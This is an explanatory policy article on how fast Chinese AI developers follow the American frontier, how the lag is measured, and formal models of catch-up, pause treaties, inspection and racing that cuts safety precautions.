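# Fast-follower diffusion in AI and the stability of competition between states

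## What fast following is and how far behind the followers are

Fast following in artificial intelligence means reaching a capability soon after the leading developer by building on what that developer has shown or made. The follower can be a company or a state. It arrives later but avoids much of the cost of discovery, because it knows from the start that the capability is possible and often roughly how it works. The term comes from business writing, where it described firms that let a pioneer prove a market before entering it. In AI it now mostly describes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their models have repeatedly come within months of the frontier models (the most capable at a given date), which are made mainly by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

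Fast following is part of diffusion, the wider spread of AI capability from the leading state to others. (Economists often use the same word for the adoption of AI across an economy, which is a different subject.) Diffusion happens through five channels. Followers learn from published research which methods worked, so they can skip many of the experiments that failed. Open-weight models have trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify, so a follower can start from a finished model or study how it works. In distillation, a follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Researchers who move between countries bring practical knowledge that papers leave out. Theft, by an insider or an intruder, can give a follower code, chip designs or the weights themselves, and a follower that steals the weights gets the model's whole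 capability at once.

Governments have much more control over some of these channels than others. Theft is a crime, and distillation usually breaches the model's terms of service, but reading a paper or downloading open weights requires no permission.

### Two claims about catch-up

The effect of catch-up on a rivalry between states is disputed. One claim is that it calms the rivalry. If a trailing state can always get within months of the leader, the leader cannot turn an early success into lasting dominance, the follower need not fear permanent exclusion, and neither gains much from racing recklessly.

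The rival claim is that the leader becomes afraid as its lead shrinks. It tightens its controls on chips and models, and it becomes less cautious because it no longer thinks it has time for caution. The follower sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back and tries harder to catch up.

Fear of losing the lead is common in American debate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that any deliberate slowdown by democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes this line and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, because people still believe China is winning even though evaluations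 keep placing Chinese models months behind. If that is right, a leading country could fear being overtaken however large its lead, and the race could intensify even if the gap doesn't close.

Whether catch-up really lowers the stakes depends on how quickly the follower could draw level, but the leader's alarm depends on what it believes, which can differ from measurements published the same day. On 17 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a report on Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, said that American leaders had until then taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. That same day, the US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed another leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, level with an American model from December 2025.

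### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"How far behind" can mean at least three things. The capability gap is the difference between what two developers' best models can do on the same date. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped improving.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 130 on some index in January, 140 in July and 150 the following January, when the follower's best model scores 140. The capability gap is then 10 points. The lag is six months, because the leader scored 140 in July. The catch-up time depends on how fast the follower improves from then on. At 12 points a year it needs ten months to reach 150, and at 30 points a year it needs four.

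The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leader had been gaining 40 points a year instead of 20, the same six-month lag would be a gap of 20 points instead of 10. So when China is said to be "only" some months behind, those months represent a larger capability gap if progress is fast.

Real data are messier, because scores rise in jumps and a follower's score seldom matches an earlier model's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), describes three ways to estimate the lag. Counting from the release of the nearest leading model above the follower's score understates the lag, while counting from the nearest one below overstates it. The third method fits trend lines to both countries' scores and measures the time between them. For Kimi K3, on a provisional score, the first two methods gave a lag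 of 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1 months.

The same analysis projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a more capable model launched in April 2026, around 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview appeared and nearly eight after Kimi K3 did. The 90% band runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, so the forecast is loose even if its assumptions hold. It also assumes that Chinese labs keep up their past pace, which they set while American labs kept producing new work to learn from. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

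### The measurements

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most explicit method for estimating a general lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability, then gives each model the score that best predicts its results.

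For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the capability gap averaged 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, which covered the period since January 2023, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend because it is small and the two periods differ greatly in length.

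The four-month estimate also depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months.

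CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates Chinese frontier models under a mandate from President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its method resembles Epoch's but works on individual tasks. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates θ and δ from the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

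On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

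CAISI's July assessment found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of a little over four months.

CAISI has a stake in the results, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the office probably has a political agenda, and contrasted the widening gap in its DeepSeek report with independent measurements that show a roughly constant one. The suspicion is fair, but CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on one science test to rule out errors in running the model. The shorter lag it found in July is also hard to reconcile with a steadily widening gap.

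The UK AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

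The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain long tasks. It also warns that the narrowing may not last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, and GLM-5.2's performance does not indicate when open models will make similar jumps.

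By contrast, Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual statistical report, found that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". It found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. In May 2023 the gap was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

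Most later figures suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, puts open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks (October). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general lag, then three to six months, might grow to nine as Chinese labs lost access to rented chips and American companies made distillation harder. The article does not show how it gets to nine months. Bloomberg Intelligence, however, concluded on 5 October that the American lead was at a record low of 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

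### Why the figures disagree

Some of the conflict comes from the units. Percentage gaps on a test are a poor measure of time, and their size depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% is the difference between 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model by 65 to 47 in late November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. The Chinese score there was 28% lower. New releases in the weeks between the two comparisons account for some of this, but hardly for a ninefold difference. Stanford's figures also mix units, since 2.7% is a relative lead and the 2023 figures are percentage points.

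An index's own figures are not always comparable over time either. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index from 17 June 2026, in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2's lag was only 3.4 months, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in March. Some of the apparent Chinese collapse, from a 9-point gap in June to an 18-point gap in November, arises because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

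Estimates of the lag made on the same day can differ by months depending on the benchmarks used. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. scaling01's explanation is that tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting, so that index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

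Capabilities also spread unevenly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, although it stood near the top of general rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. If Moonshot trained the model largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a White House official alleges, the model would have learned little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. This is conjecture, but it shows how a follower could catch up on some tests and stay far behind on others.

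Tuning to public tests is probably the larger distortion. Developers know which benchmarks reviewers will look at and can train towards them, deliberately or not. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but only models eight months old on CAISI's set, which includes tests that no developer could study in advance. CAISI's published scores show where the difference comes from.

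| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
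| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The models score close together on the first three tests. On the other three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report, the Chinese model trails by more than 30 points. Tuning may not explain all of this gap. A mathematics contest on which both models score 96% is too easy to show which is better, so newer or harder tests would show a wider gap even if nobody had trained towards the old ones. Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so it thinks its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. The estimate may also be too low because leading companies do not always release their best models, which are then left out of the comparison.

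These errors mostly make followers look closer than they are. A general lag of six to eight months for Chinese models in mid-2026 is therefore more credible than the two to four months that public tests suggest, and the evidence for near-parity is weaker still. It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks up to June, and Epoch's cyber figure for October is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so their figures can't safely be combined into one trend.

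Comparisons of open with closed models can mislead when they are used, as they often are, to compare China with the United States. In Epoch's data to May 2026, the substitution makes little difference at the top, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, is both the highest-scoring open-weight model and the highest-scoring Chinese one. Lower in the rankings and earlier in the data, the two categories match less closely. Meta, Google and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, while Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. An American open release can therefore shorten the open-weight lag without bringing any Chinese developer closer to the frontier, unless that developer downloads and uses it. A strong closed model from Alibaba would narrow the gap between the countries without appearing in the open-weight figures.

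## How long a follower needs to catch up

A follower that is six months behind might need more or less than six months to catch up with a leader that stopped. If it does its own research, it might need less time, because it would make the same progress with more chips than the leader had at that stage. It might need much longer if it mostly learns from the leader, since it would slow down as it ran out of things to learn. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) turns this into an equation and uses it to ask how long two rival states could keep to a pause in frontier development.

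### Own research and diffusion

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month, and diffusion adds a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap, G. (In the previous section, δ was the difficulty of a test task, but here it is a rate.) The follower's capability therefore grows by a + δG per month. Diffusion adds more when the gap is wider because the follower has more to learn from the leader.

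When the leader halts, every step the follower takes narrows the gap, and a narrower gap means less diffusion. The follower's speed therefore decays at the rate δ. If the gap at the halt is G₀, the speed after t months is (a + δG₀)e^(−δt). The follower draws level when the gap is zero, and at that point only its own research is left, so its speed is a. Setting the two expressions equal gives the catch-up time:

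T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both at the moment of the halt. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress at that moment is u/(1 + u).

A follower that has been keeping pace moves at a + δG₀, so its lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. With no diffusion, this ratio is 1 and the follower needs exactly its lag to catch up. The ratio grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important. Anyone who knows both the lag and the catch-up time can therefore work out how much the follower depends on the leader.

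### Six months behind, a year to catch up

Gan's main case has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which makes u about 3.9 and diffusion's share about 80%.

If one unit of capability is what the leader used to gain in a month, such a follower starts 6 units behind, gaining 1 unit a month. Its own research supplies about 0.20 of that unit, and δ is about 0.13.

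| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

A follower with no research of its own would never fully catch up. Its speed would be δG, which shrinks along with the gap, so the gap would halve every 5.2 months without reaching zero. After two years, the follower would still be behind by about a week of progress at the leader's old pace. For most purposes a rival that close has caught up, but a follower that only copies can't move ahead, however long the leader waits.

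Policies can slow the follower by reducing either diffusion or the follower's own research. With these numbers, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 16.3, and halving the follower's own research raises it to 16.4. Removing diffusion raises it to about 29.5 months, because the follower must then cover all 6 units at a fifth of its former speed.

Halving own research and halving diffusion have nearly the same effect on catch-up time only because of the inputs chosen. Gan proves that a small percentage cut in own research adds that percentage of the lag to the catch-up time, while the same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, both quantities are six months, so a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. The two effects differ at other lags, as the table shows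 by varying the lag while keeping the catch-up time at twelve months. The diffusion shares are Gan's, and the other columns are calculated from the same equation.

| Lag | Diffusion share | Catch-up if diffusion halves | Catch-up if own research halves | Catch-up with no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 18.6 months | 14.8 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 16.3 months | 16.4 months | 29.5 months |
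| 8 months | 58% | 14.5 months | 18.3 months | 19 months |

A government that wants to gain time should mainly protect its companies' methods and models if the lag is four months, but mainly restrict the follower's chips if it is eight. Current measurements are not good enough to tell which lag is correct.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research accelerates instead of staying at a constant speed, because the follower's compute keeps growing and better models help with the research. With diffusion halved, catching up takes 14.9 months, compared with 16.3 at constant speed. Slow own research prolongs the last part of the catch-up, so anything that speeds up that research reduces the effect of cutting diffusion.

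### A leader that slows down

A leader could also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap G changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles at (ν − a)/δ, where the change is zero. That is the original 6 units at the leader's old speed of 1, and 2.2 units at half speed. The follower never overtakes a leader moving at half speed, but once the gap has settled there, it would need only 6.8 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely, much less than from the original gap.

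If ν is lower than a, the resting gap is negative and the follower eventually passes the leader. With these numbers, that happens if the leader slows to less than about a fifth of its old speed. The threshold is lower in the full model. There, the leader uses 50% of its compute for capability research at full speed but can stay ahead with just under 1%, because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

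By the same formula, if the leader doubles its speed, the resting gap more than doubles, to 13.5 units. But the leader now covers that distance in 6.8 months, so the lag barely changes. The follower learns in proportion to the gap, so it speeds up when the leader does. However fast the leader goes, the resting lag can't exceed 1/δ, which here is 7.5 months. This might explain how Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier while the frontier moved faster.

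### Why a pause gives similar rivals less time

Gan is mainly concerned with treaties like the one that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart five years later. Either could cheat by continuing in secret. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up, so the catch-up time is also how long the leader has to respond.

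In the model, inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they uncover it within a response time of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it and the race resumes. Cheating stops paying when

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which works out as mw ≥ 0.383. With twelve months to respond, the inspectors need only about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

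That is a low standard. A cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, and is deterred only because it would lose more by failing than it would gain by succeeding. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring, by the same formula.

The condition depends only on m multiplied by w, so halving the response time doubles the monitoring needed. In Gan's calculation, a follower whose compute matched the leader's would close a six-month lag in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in the main case. Deterring it would therefore take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

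The catch-up takes less than six months because the follower has the leader's present compute, which is more than the leader had when it first covered this ground. Gan also gives this follower no diffusion, so the case differs from the twelve-month case in both compute and diffusion. In another of the paper's cases, which separates the two effects, a follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion keeps pace through its own research and catches up in 6.0 months. Replacing diffusion with the follower's own research therefore accounts for 6.0 months of the 7.6-month drop from 12 to 4.4, and the extra compute accounts for only 1.6. For the same measured lag, a leader that pauses can have much more time before a rival catches up if the rival depends more on the leader's progress.

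### Why the time shrinks during a pause

The follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. Companies keep building data centres to serve their customers, and in Gan's calibration compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. The models are frozen, so the gap and what the follower can learn from it stay the same. But a follower that starts cheating after a year does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

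An inspection system that is good enough on the first day can therefore become useless without any visible change in the balance between the two states. If the follower starts a secret programme at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met a one-year detection standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found the programme.

Each country will also pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5 in the example. At the cost Gan assumes, this rules out a deal once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the deal fails at month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, no deal is possible at the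 assumed cost because the response time of 4.4 months is already too short. At half the cost, a deal could begin, but by the paper's formula it would last only about five months.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) similarly warns that compute nobody is using to improve models during a treaty becomes "dry tinder", which could drive very fast progress once the treaty collapses. The organisation's treaty plan therefore includes mutually assured destruction of compute.

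Gan's finding that more compute makes a secret programme faster holds under almost any assumptions, but the dates are much less certain. Month 18.9 depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also counts being overtaken as losing. In the paper's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The short response times matter only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because a country could use it to attack or coerce the other before the race ends.

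### How good the inputs are

Both the lag and the catch-up time in the calibration come from one paragraph by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. The group puts the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It presents both figures as judgments, without showing a calculation.

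The lag is at least close to what the better measurements find. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year to catch up is harder to check, because the leader has never stopped. scaling01's projections aren't an independent test, since they continue a pace that Chinese labs set while American labs were still advancing. The same is true of the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, which reach Mythos Preview's score a little over five months after Kimi K3's launch. The one-year estimate depends on the belief that Chinese progress would slow if the leader stopped advancing, and the projections contain no evidence about that.

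Nobody has measured the 80% either. Gan acknowledges that it is implied by the model, as the share that makes a six-month lag consistent with a twelve-month catch-up. With the lag still at six months, a nine-month catch-up would imply 58%, and an eighteen-month catch-up would imply 94%. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, asks for the missing statistic on how much of each release by a non-American lab derives from the public capabilities of American models. It admits that its own evidence that Chinese progress depends on American progress is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

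A rough check against estimates of compute suggests that Gan's calibration makes the follower's own research too weak. To fit a year-long catch-up, the full model has to limit that research to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, which is 13% of the leader's speed under the model's square-root rule. An earlier analysis by the AI Futures Project gave America about five times China's compute, which would leave China with roughly 20% of the American total. Under the same rule, a follower with that much compute would do its own research at about 45% of the leader's speed. In the nearest case in Gan's paper, a follower researching at 42% of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months.

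That earlier analysis also explained the short lag differently. American chips are spread over many companies, and progress depends on how much compute a single project can concentrate. If that explanation is right, more of Chinese labs' progress comes from their own work than the calibration assumes. They may get less research out of each chip than American labs do, and a national total is a poor guide to the size of the largest single project. Still, the discrepancy is large enough that a year looks optimistic for a leader hoping to pause.

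The treatment of diffusion may err in the opposite direction, because the equation assumes that the follower learns from the leader's best model even if nobody outside the company can use it. In practice, a follower needs to be able to query a model to distil it. If 2 of the 6 units of the gap existed only in unreleased models, and nothing about those models leaked, the follower would learn from the leader for the first 4 units and cover the last 2 alone. From the earlier numbers, this works out to about 19.5 months instead of 12, a longer delay than halving diffusion would cause. Gan acknowledges that publication affects diffusion but leaves the effect out.

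A constant δ is also a simplification, because rules on access, published papers and the movement of researchers can change it from year to year. This may partly explain why the measured Chinese lag has varied so much. And δ is not fully separate from a, since a follower needs chips to train on what it has learned. The model also lets knowledge flow in only one direction, whereas *America First* points out that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered.

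Theft of a finished model fits the equation worst of all, because it closes the gap in one step, whatever the values of a and δ. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so if the United States races to superhuman AI, China might obtain the same capability almost immediately. On that view, slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

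## Why a closing gap might calm rivals or alarm them

The importance of a six-month or one-year lead depends on what a state could do with it before its rival caught up. People who expect catch-up to calm the rivalry think the state could do very little.

### Why a short lead might be worth little

The argument that a closing gap might calm rivals starts from the claim that AI improves continuously, so there is no finish line that only one state crosses. If the follower is never more than months behind, being first is worth less than it seems, and a state gives up less by slowing down to make its systems safer.

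Alvin Graylin makes most of this case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, puts the American lead at two to three months, which is shorter than the better tests suggest. His most useful evidence is about how slowly armed forces adopt software. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work, and he cites reports that it planned its recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. If the lead were six months and certification took twelve, the rival would have an equivalent model before American forces could use theirs. Graylin concludes that the leader would have to use an untested system in an all-out first strike to get much from its lead, and that the retaliation would be devastating for both countries.

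The essayist Gwern Branwen uses the same idea to challenge people who favour racing. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* supposes that the United States builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most intellectual work) a year or two before China, and asks what it would do next. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, seek the United Nations' approval for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Meanwhile, the American success would have shown every other country that AGI is possible and given it something to copy. Branwen asks advocates of racing which option they have in mind, and why a government would choose it over some easier stopgap.

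The challenge is strongest if the leader would do nothing with its lead. A leader could use sabotage or air strikes to make a short lead last, and a follower that thinks the leader might do so has little reason to stay calm. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also disputes the idea that armed forces adopt AI too slowly for a short lead to matter. Anthropic expects that a state could field new capabilities for autonomous targeting or finding software flaws in weeks. This is more plausible for hacking, which needs no new hardware, than for most other military uses.

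### Why a state might act before it loses its lead

The opposing arguments come largely from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in 1978. Governments can't be sure of each other's intentions, so steps one takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, since a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them.

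The follower may build a near-frontier model only to avoid being at the leader's mercy, but the leader sees a rival acquiring powerful hacking tools. Catching up can therefore lead to tighter controls and a more intense race even if neither side has aggressive aims.

The commitment problem can produce conflict even when both governments understand each other perfectly. Robert Powell set out the logic in a 2006 article on the causes of war. Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 to it. Next year its chance will be only 40%. The rising state will then expect 50 from a war, so it will concede at most the other 50. It can promise 60 today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining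 state therefore expects to do better by fighting now than by accepting any settlement it could get next year.

If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60%, the rising state would concede up to 70 rather than fight, and both states would prefer some settlements to war. A loss of power may therefore rule out a bargain if it is large, but not if it is small.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, apply this reasoning to new military technologies. They find that when one state already has the technology, war is more likely if the coming shift in power is large, likely and durable. Fast following makes the shift likely, but it may not be large, since the follower only catches up, or durable, since the leader may pull ahead again with its next model. A war over AI models therefore looks improbable, but the same logic can justify milder preventive action,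 such as chip controls or sabotage.

The follower can face a commitment problem too. If it expects the leader's advantage to become permanent, it is the declining state and has a reason to act before that happens. A wide and growing lead can therefore provoke preventive action, just as a shrinking one can.

All of this depends, as Graylin's argument does, on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives. If such a lead gives little, the leader has no reason to take drastic steps to keep it.

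### How closeness affects safety

A state can also respond to a close rival by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0.8, each team thinks a rival's safe victory would be 80% as bad as a disaster.

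Suppose e is 0.8 and both teams know that the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader takes every precaution, the laggard can win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. Winning this way is worth almost 0.6 to the laggard, compared with 0.2 if the leader wins, so it does. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.5, the point at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. To win, the laggard would then have to cut its safety to 0.1, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The leader still wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster.

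In general, if G is the gap in capability, the winner's safety is G/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − G/e.

| Leader's advantage (G) | Risk of disaster if e = 0.8 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 75% |

Armstrong and his co-authors treat the gap and enmity as independent, but fast following could plausibly reduce both. If the loser could catch up within months, a rival's victory would be less of a calamity, so enmity would be lower. In their model, halving both leaves the risk unchanged. A gap of 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8 carries a 50% risk, and so does a gap of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4. Catch-up therefore makes the modeled race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

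States could also lower the stakes by agreeing to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the same model, but for companies rather than states. Under its formula, if the winner gives half its gains to causes whose funding the rivals consider 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. At a gap of 0.4, this lowers the risk from 50% to 20%. Between states, however, such a pledge has its own commitment problem, because the winner may become powerful enough to ignore it.

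The model measures the gap in units of precaution, where 1 is the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. Converting the gap into months requires an estimate of how much time precautions add. If full precautions would delay an AI model by three months, a leader six months ahead can take them all and still finish first, whatever the level of enmity. If full precautions would add a year, the same lead is only 0.5 units, and at an enmity of 0.8 the risk is about 38%.

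Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worries that a close race would discourage precautions that delay an AI system or slow it down. Developers may be able to design some safety measures only after the rest of the system is working, and he imagines one that takes a further six months. A developer with a large lead can stop to do that work, but in a close race it would lose the lead to someone less careful. A close race would also discourage the leader from using a safe system that ran much more slowly than an unsafe one. Openness makes the race closer because when a developer publishes its algorithms and code, its rivals lack only chips and data. It also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

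If Gan is right that China would need a year to catch up with a halted leader, the United States could pause for the six months and still be slightly ahead. Bostrom thinks openness also has advantages. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and he favours openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. But he doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because systems built from the same published designs could share the same flaw.

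The follower's own systems may also be dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that only the most advanced system can cause a disaster, so a follower that catches up adds no danger directly. They also assume that a rival's progress never reduces the leader's incentive to keep developing, and this incentive can push development past the point where a monopolist would stop. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the loser's precautions affect safety too. The more those precautions matter, the less careful both states become, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In one version of their model, with an enmity of 0.9, safety falls by 45% when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

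For frontier AI, the second assumption seems closer to the truth. A follower a few months behind can still have an accident or lose control of its system, and most harmful uses of a frontier model remain possible with a slightly weaker one.

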